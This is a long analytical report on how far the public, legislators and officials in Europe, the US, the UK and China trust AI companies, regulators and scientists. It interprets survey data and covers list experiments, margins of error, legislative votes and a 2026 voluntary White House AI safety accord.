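An EU-wide percentage is an average weighted by population, so Germany counts for far more than Luxembourg. It can hide large differences between countries. In the Eurobarometer, Sweden and Portugal were both among the three countries most positive about the influence of science and technology on society. But Swedes were among the Europeans who felt best informed about scientific, medical and environmental developments, while the Portuguese were among those who felt least informed.

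Romania differs from the EU average mainly in how informed people feel about environmental problems. Of the 1,046 Romanians interviewed, 9% felt very well informed and 31% felt poorly informed, compared with 23% and 21% across the EU. The share of Romanians who felt poorly informed had risen by 11 points since 2021, compared with 3 points across the EU.

None of these figures measures trust in companies, but they suggest that people can view technology favourably with quite different amounts of knowledge about it. Favourable views in a country therefore don't show that its people have examined what companies say about technology. The Portuguese result also gives little support to the idea that people must feel informed before they can be positive.

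Because of the pandemic, the Commission's pollsters worked online in many countries in 2021, and the method changed completely in Sweden and Portugal but not in every country. This is one reason to be cautious about the 4-point fall since then, to 57%, in the share choosing university scientists. Differences between countries are also uncertain, with a margin of error of at least 4.4 points when each country has about 1,000 interviews.

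### Trusting the regulator instead of the company

Most airline passengers have no opinion on whether their plane's manufacturer is honest. They assume that a regulator has checked the plane. Trust in a regulator could likewise make people more comfortable with AI, in two ways. People might rely on the regulator and ignore what the company says, so their trust in the company could stay low without affecting what they do. Or they might believe the company more, because a regulator could catch it lying. A survey question about how comfortable people are with AI can't distinguish between these two effects.

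In the UK government's tracker, 67% trusted regulators and 33% trusted social media companies, so at least 34% of the online sample trusted regulators but not those companies. In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. NatCen, which worked with both institutes, reports that this view is common across political orientations.

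Trust in other industries also fits the theory. Banks and pharmaceutical companies are among the most heavily regulated businesses in Britain, and in the tracker 68% of people trusted banks and 68% trusted pharmaceutical researchers. In Ipsos' survey, scientists at pharmaceutical companies were 12 points ahead of those at other private companies. But gratitude for vaccines could also explain the trust in pharmaceutical researchers, as could the tracker's use of "researchers", a friendlier word than "companies". Regulation doesn't guarantee trust either. Britain closely regulates its water and energy suppliers, yet trust in utility companies fell in 2022 amid an energy crisis and anger about sewage.

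An experiment within the tracker gives the strongest reason to doubt that safeguards easily make up for distrust of a company. Savanta showed people pairs of arrangements for sharing personal data and asked which they preferred. The arrangements varied in who shared the data, who received it, what it was for and what safeguard applied. The organisations sharing and receiving the data together accounted for over 70% of people's preferences, and the safeguards for 15%. Big technology companies put people off more than any other organisation, especially as recipients.

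The experiment was about data, though, and respondents had to choose one of the two arrangements even if they disliked both. The percentages also depend on which options the researchers included. The NHS and a big technology company differ greatly, while the safeguards may have looked much alike. One safeguard let members of the public decide whether certain uses were allowed, which is very different from having a regulator that can inspect and fine a company.

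People's trust in a public body may not extend to the companies it works with, either. In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 83% of respondents were concerned about public sector bodies sharing data with private companies to train AI.

Trust in an AI regulator would depend heavily on whether people saw it as separate from ministers. If it looked like an arm of the government, it might start with the government's level of trust, which was 29 points below that of regulators in the tracker. Parker reports that 84% of people were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. The 89% who wanted independent regulation in the institute's 2025 poll were judging a label rather than an actual body, as were the Americans who favoured "independent experts".

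People can also depend on a regulator without trusting it. In the Eurobarometer, 53% agreed that "we have no option but to trust those governing science and technology". Someone who feels that way might use an AI product every day because it is legal, yet believe neither the company that made it nor the officials who allowed it.

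## Comparing China with Western countries

When surveys ask the same question in several countries, Chinese respondents report far more trust in AI companies than Americans, Britons or Germans do. Part of that difference is probably real, but the surveys can't show how much. Chinese respondents give high ratings to almost everyone pollsters ask about, and those who answer online surveys are mostly educated city dwellers. People who live under an authoritarian government may also be careful about what they tell a stranger. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking at how much less people trust AI companies than scientists within each country, instead of comparing the countries' percentages directly.

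### Telling the truth about generative AI

Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust every year, asked the international survey question that comes closest to measuring trust in sources of information. For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries from 17 to 27 October 2025. Respondents used a nine-point scale to rate how far they trusted various people "to tell you the truth about generative AI". Edelman counts the top four points as trust.

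In China, 87% trusted scientists and technical experts at companies that help develop AI, compared with 47% in the UK and Germany and 43% in the United States. The gap between China and the United States was wider for chief executives, at 83% to 27%.

Unlike most of the surveys in other countries, this survey asks about trust in what people say, though not specifically in what they say about danger. Someone could trust a company's engineers to explain how a chatbot works but doubt that they would admit to a serious flaw in it. The question about chief executives also covers those of banks and supermarkets, not just AI companies.

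### Confidence in companies and governments

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers many more countries, but it measures confidence in how organisations act rather than in what they say about AI risk. Respondents rated their confidence in various bodies to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public. More than 90% in China had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies. In the group of countries with the lowest confidence, the share ranged from 60% in France to 46% in New Zealand, with the UK and the United States in between.

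"Moderate" was the middle answer on a five-point scale, so these figures count lukewarm respondents as confident. Across the advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, but only 30% had high or very high confidence. The study's examples of big technology companies include Huawei and Tencent as well as Google, Meta and OpenAI, so Chinese and American respondents were probably thinking of different companies.

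Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes an Ipsos survey from spring 2025 that asked people whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Americans' trust was the lowest among the 30 countries with a published result. Ipsos supplied Chinese data for other questions in the survey, but there is no Chinese figure for this one. Laughlin reports Morning Consult's comparison of net trust in ChatGPT, which is the share of people who trust the brand minus the share who distrust it. That comparison has no Chinese figure either.

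| Question | US | UK | EU countries | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust company AI experts to tell the truth about generative AI (Edelman, October 2025) | 43% | 47% | Germany 47% | 87% |
| Trust government regulators to tell the truth about generative AI (same survey) | 25% | 36% | Germany 33% | Not asked |
| At least moderate confidence in big technology companies on AI (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) | 46–60% | 46–60% | France 60% | Over 90% |
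| Trust own government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos, 2025, in Stanford HAI) | 31% | 39% | Hungary 33%, France 42%, Germany 49%, Poland 61% | No data |
| Net trust in ChatGPT (Laughlin, April 2026) | +18 | +11 | Netherlands +10, France +20, Germany +22, Spain +36 | No data |

The countries in the EU column differ a good deal. Poland and Hungary are 28 points apart on trust in government, while Germany and the United States are 18 points apart. Germany is the only EU member in Edelman's poll, and its results can't represent the other 26.

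Most of the empty cells in the last column are for questions about government. Edelman asked people in the other four countries about government leaders, regulators and their own political leaning, but did not ask these questions in China. One reason may be that China requires foreign organisations to run surveys through licensed local firms, and officials must approve surveys on social questions in advance. Without these questions, Edelman's poll cannot show whether Chinese people believe companies or the state more when the two disagree.

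### What other countries think of Chinese regulation

Pew Research Center's spring 2025 survey covered 25 countries but not China, so its results on China show how people elsewhere see the Chinese government, not what people in China think. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. A median of 60% distrusted China on this subject. Each median is the result for the middle country when all 25 are put in order.

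People usually think better of their own government. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the United States 44% did and 47% did not, according to Stanford HAI, and 43% trusted the EU. The 44% is 13 points higher than the figure Ipsos found in the same season. Pew asked about regulating "effectively" and Ipsos about regulating "responsibly", and people may think a government can control companies without expecting it to use that power well.

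If a Chinese AI company based its safety claims on approval from regulators in Beijing, those claims would probably not reassure many people in the countries Pew surveyed, whatever Chinese people thought of them.

### Who takes part in Chinese surveys

The Chinese figures come from people who join online panels. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 76% of the Chinese respondents had a university degree, compared with 56% of the Americans and 50% of the Britons. People with degrees trusted AI more than others did in the study. The Chinese sample was also more urban than the country as a whole, and only 10% of it was over 65, compared with 17% of the population.

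A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 95% of Chinese graduates and 75% of non-graduates have confidence in the companies. A sample with 76% graduates would then give

0.76 × 95% + 0.24 × 75% = 90%.

If graduates are only a fifth of all adults, the figure for the whole country is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%.

So even a large difference between graduates and everyone else would lower the Chinese figure by only 11 points, leaving it well above France's 60%. The University of Melbourne and KPMG also checked whether age and education explained the differences between countries, and found that the pattern remained. But no adjustment can show whether farmers with little schooling who join online survey panels think like their neighbours who don't.

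Edelman set quotas for age, sex and region in China, but not for education or urban or rural residence. It warns that online samples skew younger, richer and more urban in countries where fewer people have internet access. But by its own figures, 92% of people in China are online, almost the same share as in the United States, so any skew in the Chinese sample is more likely to come from who signs up for surveys than from who has internet access.

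The shortage of older people in Chinese polls probably matters less than it would elsewhere, because trust in AI differs little by age in China. There, 88% of adults under 35 and 86% of those over 54 trusted AI. In the UK the figures were 59% and 18%, so a British poll with too few older people would greatly overstate trust.

The Chinese figure also changes more between surveys than opinion plausibly would. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector*, released in August 2025, put trust in AI at 72% in China and 32% in the United States. The October poll found 87% in China and again 32% in the United States. A 15-point rise is far too large to be ordinary sampling error, and it seems as likely to reflect a change in who answered as a change in opinion.

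### High ratings for everyone

Edelman's Chinese respondents rated eleven kinds of people on whether they tell the truth about generative AI. Ratings ranged only from 80% for the heads of non-profit organisations to 88% for friends and family. Online influencers got 84%, about the same as co-workers. Americans' ratings of the same eleven ranged from 27% to 71%.

One possible cause is a habit of giving favourable answers. People in some countries use the top of a scale more freely than people in others, so a 7 from one person can mean the same as a 5 from another. A person who gives everybody a 7 or an 8 will count as trusting everybody. Another possible cause is boredom with a long list of ratings.

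Agreement bias is probably not the main cause of high Chinese trust, because it should also have raised agreement with criticisms of AI. The China summary of University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 10% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 45% in the study's United States summary.

According to Ipsos (2026), 79% of people in China say they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in the Asia-Pacific markets it surveyed. If the same people had answered this question and Edelman's, at least 66% would have said both that they trust AI and that they do not always trust it. The two answers are compatible, because people who generally trust AI may still doubt it sometimes. People who tend to say yes to survey questions would also be likely to give both answers.

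Edelman avoided this problem in one question by making people choose the more likely of two statements, that business leaders would be honest with employees about job losses from generative AI or that they would not. In China 61% chose honesty, compared with 30% in the United States. This 31-point gap is still large, but it is much smaller than the 56-point gap in trust in chief executives. The comparison is rough because the questions cover different subjects, but it suggests that the rating scale exaggerates a real difference.

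### Caution and list experiments

Some respondents may praise an institution because they are afraid to criticise it. Political scientists test for this with a list experiment, which lets people reveal an opinion without anyone knowing what they answered.

The researcher divides respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees a short list of harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I cook at home most evenings", and says how many are true of them, but not which ones. The second group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added, for instance "I trust the national government". Because the groups are alike apart from chance, any difference in the average count must come from the extra statement. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.5, the estimated share who trust the government is

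2.5 − 1.9 = 0.6, or 60%.

The researcher then asks other people the question directly. If 85% of them say they trust the government, the 25-point difference is an estimate of how many conceal their distrust.

Two sets of experiments in China found differences of about this size or larger. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey and found support for the regime 24.5 to 26.5 points higher when they asked directly. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found support for the Communist Party above 90% with direct questions and between 50% and 70% with list experiments. They regard the list estimates as a ceiling, since the method may not remove all fear. Robinson and Tannenberg found concealment most common among wealthy, urban, female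 and younger respondents, and online panels tend to reach wealthy, young city dwellers.

List experiments have weaknesses of their own. They are imprecise, because the harmless statements add noise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.124, or 12.4 points.

Asking the same 1,000 people directly gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A list experiment would need about 8,000 people in each group to match that.

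Careless respondents cause a bigger problem. Suppose a share *c* of people type in any number that looks reasonable, however long the list is. They add nothing to the difference between the groups, so if the true level of trust is *t*, the experiment will find

(1 − c)t.

If 90% of people trust the government and 20% are careless, the result is 72%, and 18% of the population would seem to be hiding their views when nobody was. Carelessness alone would produce a 25-point difference only if 28% of respondents were careless. That is more than the 18% of Americans who fell for at least one trap question in Mercer's opt-in survey, so carelessness might account for much of the difference but probably not all of it.

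Respondents in both studies answered questions about the regime, so the results don't transfer directly to companies. As a rough test, subtracting 25 points from the 87% who trusted company experts leaves 62%, still 15 points above the UK figure. The true correction is probably smaller, because complaining about a technology firm is safer than complaining about the Party.

### Comparing companies with scientists in each country

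The table compares the gap in each country between Edelman's ratings for people who work on AI at companies and for "scientists or AI researchers" in general. It uses gaps because if people in one country add the same amount to every rating they give, subtracting one rating from another removes that amount.

| Country | Company AI experts | Scientists or AI researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
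| UK | 47% | 60% | −13 |
| US | 43% | 53% | −10 |
| Germany | 47% | 55% | −8 |
| Brazil | 65% | 72% | −7 |
| China | 87% | 87% | 0 |

People in four of the countries trust experts somewhat less if they work for a company, but people in China apparently do not. The size of this drop in trust differs by only 8 to 13 points between China and the three Western countries, while the raw levels of trust differ by 40 points or more.

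A researcher at Google could count as an AI researcher, so the comparison does not cleanly separate companies from universities. The Melbourne and KPMG study asked about universities and research institutions directly. In advanced economies, 85% had at least moderate confidence in them and 64% in big technology companies, a gap of 21 points. In emerging economies, where the study places China, the figures were 88% and 84%. In China alone, more than 90% had confidence in the companies, so any lead for universities and research institutions must be under 10 points.

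Gaps in trust between sources can mislead when every source scores close to the maximum, because there is no room for a large gap to appear. Edelman's cut-off makes this worse. A Chinese respondent who gives researchers a 9 and company experts a 6 trusts the researchers more, but counts as trusting both. Average scores would show the difference, but the published report gives only percentages.

Counting people with low confidence, rather than those who trust, leaves more room for suspicion of companies to show. In emerging economies, low confidence in big technology companies was 1.3 times as common as low confidence in universities (16% and 12%). In advanced economies, it was 2.4 times as common (36% and 15%). Even on this measure, suspicion of companies is weaker in emerging economies.

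The same calculation brings China closer to the West on chief executives, who trail AI researchers by 4 points in China and 26 in the United States. In China, 17% of respondents did not trust chief executives and 13% did not trust researchers, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 1.6 in the United States. The few Chinese respondents who were willing to give low ratings gave them to chief executives more often than to researchers, as respondents did everywhere else.

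Chinese and American respondents both trust companies based in their own country more than foreign ones, and by almost the same margin. In Edelman (2026), trust in China was 90% for domestic companies and 73% for foreign ones, a gap of 17 points. The American figures were 60% and 44%, a gap of 16 points. Trust in both kinds of company was about 30 points higher in China, so Chinese respondents trusted foreign companies more than Americans trusted American ones.

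### Companies that answer to the state

A Chinese respondent who trusts an AI company may really be trusting the government to control it. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The state also punishes large firms when it chooses to. In 2021 regulators fined the online retailer Alibaba about 18 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Someone who knows this could reasonably assume that a company wouldn't dare to lie about a dangerous product, or that officials would stop it if it did.

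The Melbourne and KPMG figures fit this account. In China, 49% of respondents knew of laws or policies on AI in their country and 69% thought current safeguards were sufficient, compared with 11% and 29% in the United States. The study found that confidence in institutions and safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI across all countries.

State control does less to explain why 73% of Chinese respondents trusted foreign companies, since most of those companies answer to other governments. It could also make some company statements harder to believe. A firm that needs official approval has a reason to keep quiet about a danger that would embarrass the officials who approved it, and a warning that Beijing dislikes might never reach the public.

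### Real confidence or a product of the surveys

One reason to take Chinese trust as real is people's experience with AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, suggest that AI offers people in emerging economies larger benefits and opportunities, which encourages them to trust it. In China, 82% said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI, compared with 61% in the United States. Chinese respondents were also more likely to report negative outcomes, at 51% compared with 39% of Americans.

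High trust is also common in emerging economies where people can criticise companies and governments openly, so fear of the state can't explain it there. India was among the countries where over 90% had confidence in big technology companies, and Laughlin found net trust in ChatGPT of +73 in India and +56 in Brazil.

Brazilians trusted company AI experts much more than Americans did, but their trust still varied widely by source, from 40% for influencers to 78% for "someone like me". Chinese respondents were unusual in trusting influencers and AI researchers almost equally. That similarity, the jump from 72% to 87% and the list experiments are the best evidence that the Chinese figures are partly a product of the surveys. China's high ratings also extend beyond AI. In a regional report, Edelman (2026) puts average trust in business, government, media and non-profit organisations at 80 for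 China and 47 for the United States. That 33-point gap is three-quarters as large as the 44-point gap between the two countries in trust in company AI experts.

Jones (2026) offers a third explanation in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, an article for the news site Semafor. In Edelman's 2026 survey, trust in technology companies was again about 30 points higher in China than in the United States, and the gap was larger for AI companies. Jones attributes the Chinese figure to tight control of information and a restricted press. On this view, people answer sincerely but have heard less that might change their minds. Their trust would then be fragile, because one scandal that got past the censors could do it a lot of damage.

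Chinese people probably trust AI companies more than Westerners do, since the difference remains when respondents are forced to choose between answers and after a generous correction for people concealing their views. The surveys can't show whether Chinese people trust companies as much as they trust independent scientists, because the ratings are too close to the top of the scale.

Organisations based outside China designed all of these international surveys, and published research from Chinese institutions on whom people believe about AI danger is hard to find. A China-based pollster could learn more by asking people to choose between sources that disagree. One question could ask whether they believe a Chinese AI company that calls its new model safe or a university scientist who calls it dangerous, and another could replace the Chinese company with an American one. A list experiment with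 the statement "I believe AI companies when they say their products are safe" would show whether people exaggerate that belief when a pollster asks directly. The pollster would need about 16,000 respondents to measure the belief to within 3 percentage points.

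## Finding out what legislators and officials believe

Legislators and officials decide whether AI companies have to prove what they say about risk, so it matters whether they believe it. Most surveys of them have been about regulation or the technology itself. The nearest thing to a measure of whom they trust is a survey of 129 American state legislative offices, in which Republicans thought it more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies. Laws, votes and agreements are also evidence, but they are easy to misread, because a legislator can vote to audit a company while believing everything it says.

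### Why officials are hard to survey

A pollster who wants 1,000 American adults can keep sending invitations until enough people accept. Legislators are harder to survey because there are few of them (Britain's House of Commons has only 650 members) and they are busy and ignore most surveys. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey about AI to 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021. They got answers from 129 offices, about 2%, which they describe as a typical response rate.

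Those 129 legislators resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, chamber and years of service, though 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. It is much harder to check whether their interest in AI was typical. Offices that answer a survey on AI probably care more about the subject than those that don't.

Some answers may also have come from aides, since the survey accepted staff as well as legislators. An aide's opinion matters, because aides often write the briefings legislators rely on, but it may differ from the legislator's. A report of what "legislators believe" should therefore make clear who completed the survey.

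Politicians also think about how an answer will look. A politician whose party opposes regulation may tell a pollster that companies are trustworthy, whatever they say in private. Anonymity helps, but less in a small group, where a table broken down by party and region can identify a respondent. Some pollsters therefore ask politicians what their colleagues think.

### Polls of British MPs

YouGov questioned 108 MPs online from 3 to 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023*, 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The news site DIGIT reported that 60% put safety first in the introduction of AI, while 14% put innovation and growth first.

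The MPs had little faith in the bodies that might check a company's claims. Verdict reported that 69% lacked confidence in British regulators on AI, and only 6% thought existing regulators had the necessary skills. An MP who doesn't understand the technology or trust the regulator has to take the company's word or doubt it without being able to say why. The published results don't show which was more common. The poll's findings on trust, which Carter covers in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, are about uses of AI rather than companies' claims. For example, 57% of MPs were comfortable with AI filtering emails for spam or fraud, and 46% were uncomfortable with it deciding credit scores and insurance premiums.

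About half of the MPs elected in 2024 were new to the Commons, so the 2023 results are now mostly out of date. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports a newer poll of 102 MPs, which Yonder conducted in early 2026. Teneo advises companies on communications and wanted to know which arguments work, so it gave MPs six arguments against using more AI and asked which "would be most persuasive to MPs". Fraud and abuse came first with 31%. The argument that AI is developing faster than regulation and could do irreversible harm got 29%, and the loss of middle-income jobs got 17%.

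The words "to MPs" let respondents be frank without admitting to a view of their own. But the answers then measure what MPs think will persuade other MPs, while Teneo's report describes them as the MPs' own worries. An MP who thinks talk of irreversible harm is nonsense could still choose it after seeing it persuade colleagues.

Teneo also asked MPs to pick one of six reassurances about AI. A third chose the argument that AI will probably add to more jobs than it replaces, and a quarter chose the argument that a human will stay involved in decisions. Only 10% chose the fact that a government institute tests advanced models before deployment. Because MPs could pick only one answer, that low figure doesn't show that they dismiss outside checks. Government testing, strict rules for high-risk AI and international cooperation got 36% between them. None of the six was a company's own statement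 that its model is safe, so the poll didn't measure how MPs would respond to one.

### The margin of error in a small population

The usual margin of error assumes that the sample is a tiny part of the population. This isn't true of a poll of MPs. Once 100 out of 650 have answered, the pollster knows what those 100 said and has to estimate the views of only 550 others. The finite population correction allows for this. For a sample of *n* people from a population of *N*, the pollster multiplies the usual margin by

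√((N − n)/(N − 1)).

Suppose half of 100 randomly chosen MPs say they believe what AI companies say about risk. The uncorrected margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25/100) = 9.8 points.

The correction is √(550/649) = 0.92, so the margin falls to

9.8 × 0.92 = 9.0 points.

That is a small improvement for having reached 15% of the House. Getting the margin down to 3 points would require answers from 404 MPs. With answers from 100 of the European Parliament's 720 members, the margin would be 9.1 points. For the 129 state legislative offices, the correction changes the margin by less than a tenth of a point, because they are such a small share of all such offices.

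In Teneo's poll, fraud's 2-point lead over irreversible harm could therefore easily be due to chance. The party figures are less reliable still, because they compare 72 Labour MPs with 21 Conservatives. Even after the correction, the margin of error for the Conservatives is nearly 20 points.

The correction also assumes that every MP was equally likely to end up in the sample. If 60 out of 100 MPs say they believe the companies, the formula gives a range of roughly 51% to 69%. But if the MPs who ignored the survey differ from those who answered, the true figure could in principle be anywhere from 9% (if no other MP believes the companies) to 94% (if all the others do). Neither extreme is likely, but persuading another 50 reluctant MPs to answer would improve the estimate more than any formula could.

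### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local officials are easier to reach than national politicians because there are so many of them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys by CivicPulse, a non-profit that specialises in polling officials. CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It got 524 complete responses in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and 504 in spring 2023.

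| Local officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall figure rose 18 points, and chance could explain a change of about 6. The share of officials who expected the effects of AI up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

The survey questions did not cover trust in companies. In May 2023, as the second survey was starting, the heads of several AI companies signed a statement comparing the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war. Some officials may have believed them, while others may have formed their views by trying ChatGPT or reading about students cheating with it. More than half of the officials across the two surveys felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, which suggests that many would have had to rely on somebody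 else's account of the risks.

### Whom state legislators listen to

Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups, including private companies, academics, the federal government and the media, by how important it is for policymakers to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. With roughly 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats, chance would explain only a little over a third of that gap.

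Legislators from both parties ranked academics highly. On AI policy in general, Democrats ranked them second on average and Republicans third. On ethical and social implications, both parties ranked them second. This gap between the parties is smaller than the partisan gap in the public's trust in university scientists, perhaps because the survey asked about a specific use of academics' knowledge, or because the few legislators who answered were unusually interested in evidence.

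Legislators can think it important to listen to companies without believing them. A legislator might want to hear from a company because it employs people in the district, or because a new law would cost it money. The label "private companies" also covers insurers and employers who merely use AI. And only 8% of Republicans wanted the industry to regulate itself with little oversight, while 53% wanted the government to monitor AI without formally regulating it and 38% wanted formal regulation.

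A question about a situation legislators actually face would come closer to measuring trust in the source. For instance, researchers could ask legislators whether, if a company told their committee that its new model was low-risk, they would accept the claim, ask to see the evidence, or want an outsider to confirm it.

### Emailing facts and stories to legislators

Researchers can avoid low response rates by watching what legislators do instead of asking them questions. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two of the researchers behind that survey, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office got one of six messages at random, along with an invitation to a webinar on AI (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

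Each message combined one of three kinds of content with one of two themes, the ethics of AI or economic and technological competition. Some offices got expert information with a fact sheet. Others got a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or one about the growing competition between the United States and China. A control group got only basic background on the think tank. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

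The published paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the control messages. These increases are relative, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 12.8% of the expert information group and 13.4% of the story group would have. The researchers concluded that stories work as well as expert information, and that legislators were as interested in ethics as in economics. Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

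People studying trust may find the experiment's method more useful than its results. It counts offices that ignore the email as not engaged, so the findings describe nearly all state legislators, not just the 2% willing to answer surveys. But every email came from the same think tank, so the results can't show whether legislators would have paid more or less attention to OpenAI or a university. Clicks also measure curiosity, and an aide may open a fact sheet to argue against it. A researcher studying trust in sources would send identical text from different organisations, with their consent, and see which offices asked for proof.

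Researchers can test legislators' beliefs more rigorously by working with them in person. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes providing information about bills at random in a Southern state legislature and measuring whether legislators changed their positions. The programme also covers research on how lawmakers copy one another. When a legislator joins a new committee mid-term, that legislator's usual cosponsors start voting with them more often on the committee's subjects. If AI policy works this way, most members take their view of a company's safety claims from a few specialists, and a poll that gives every member equal weight could miss whether those specialists believe the company.

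### Speeches and hearings

Politicians also state their views publicly without being surveyed. In a Commons debate on 10 December 2025, the MP Iqbal Mohamed said that AI posed a significant risk and called for regulation. He argued that inspectors can audit services that humans provide, but that no similar way of enforcing the rules exists for AI tools (Hansard, 2025). Someone who wants AI audited is unlikely to be satisfied with a developer's assurances. It is harder to tell whether Mohamed believes the companies' warnings. He agrees that the risk is serious, but he could have reached that view from academic research, constituents' letters or his own experience with computers.

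Questions at hearings reveal less about what legislators believe, because committee members often already know the answers. At the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, Baroness Lawrence asked the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy whether big tech could "be trusted to self-regulate and respect human rights". She may have asked because she doubts it herself, or because she wanted a well-known critic's answer in the transcript.

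A committee's final report is better evidence, because members have to agree on its wording and usually explain which testimony persuaded them. A researcher could list every claim about risk that companies made to the committee and record whether the committee accepted it outright, accepted it only with outside confirmation, rejected it or left it out of the report. The researcher would need to count warnings and reassurances separately.

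Even then, the reasons politicians give in public are partly tactical. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. When opponents objected, the bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. He may have believed both arguments, but he chose to emphasize the one that could get the bill passed.

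### What a vote reveals

Stated trust is what people say about whether they trust a source, and revealed trust is what their decisions show about whether they rely on it. Revealed trust has the advantage that decisions carry consequences. For example, a legislator might tell a pollster that AI companies are honest, then vote to make them hand over their test results. The vote would at least show that the legislator doesn't think the companies' honesty is enough.

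But a vote for outside checks can come from someone who trusts the company. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a probability *p* that a company's claim of low risk is false. A false claim would cause harm worth *H*, and an audit that costs *C* would prevent it. The audit is worth having if

p × H > C.

If the harm would be $1 billion and the audit costs $10 million, the legislator should support the audit whenever *p* is above 1%. Even someone who is 95% sure the company is right would vote for it. If the legislator thinks audits would cost the country $600 million by letting foreign rivals catch up, even a 50% chance that the company is wrong would not justify an audit. So a vote mostly reflects how the legislator weighs the stakes, and it shows only roughly how much they trust the company.

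Idaho's law also shows how other interests make it hard to infer legislators' beliefs from their votes. The Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously to open the software's documentation to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The vote could reflect distrust of developers' claims, but some legislators may have been helping an established industry against a new one. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting the bill, and its members stood to lose business if courts released more people without bail.

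Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition is slightly better evidence of whom lawmakers believe, because the sources were on opposite sides. Six academics testified in favour of restrictions. Witnesses from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, testified against restrictions. The law passed with some Republican votes. Colorado's law on AI in insurance had passed on a party-line vote a year earlier, when no academics testified and ten insurance associations opposed the bill or sought major changes. Republicans may have found the academics more credible than Clearview. But a police chiefs' association also supported a pause in buying the technology, and Jacobson and colleagues point out that Clearview had little experience of lobbying.

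In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September 2026 to support a bill that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government did not consider a ban the right approach. The signatories clearly take the danger as seriously as the companies' own warnings suggest they should, but apparently doubt that the companies can be left to manage it. They make up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. The rest may have disagreed, followed their party or never seen the letter, and a government that believes the warnings can still reject a ban because it would be hard to enforce.

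The same caution applies to the European Parliament, which approved the EU's AI Act in 2024. The vote shows that a majority of members wanted binding rules on AI. A member could have supported the law because they believed companies were hiding risks, because they found the companies' warnings convincing, or because they thought 27 different national laws would be worse for business.

### The White House accord and compulsory checks

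On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Claims Journal reported that the executives agreed to its measures in place of new federal rules.

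Trump spoke as though he trusted the companies. He praised their "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) and said they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The first phrase implies trust in the companies' integrity, but someone who expects rivals to police each other may be relying only on their wish to catch a competitor out.

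Under the accord, each company is to set up strong internal controls, work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether those controls function, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. Rugaber and colleagues also quote its statement that it may in time make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and planned to name someone to oversee it.

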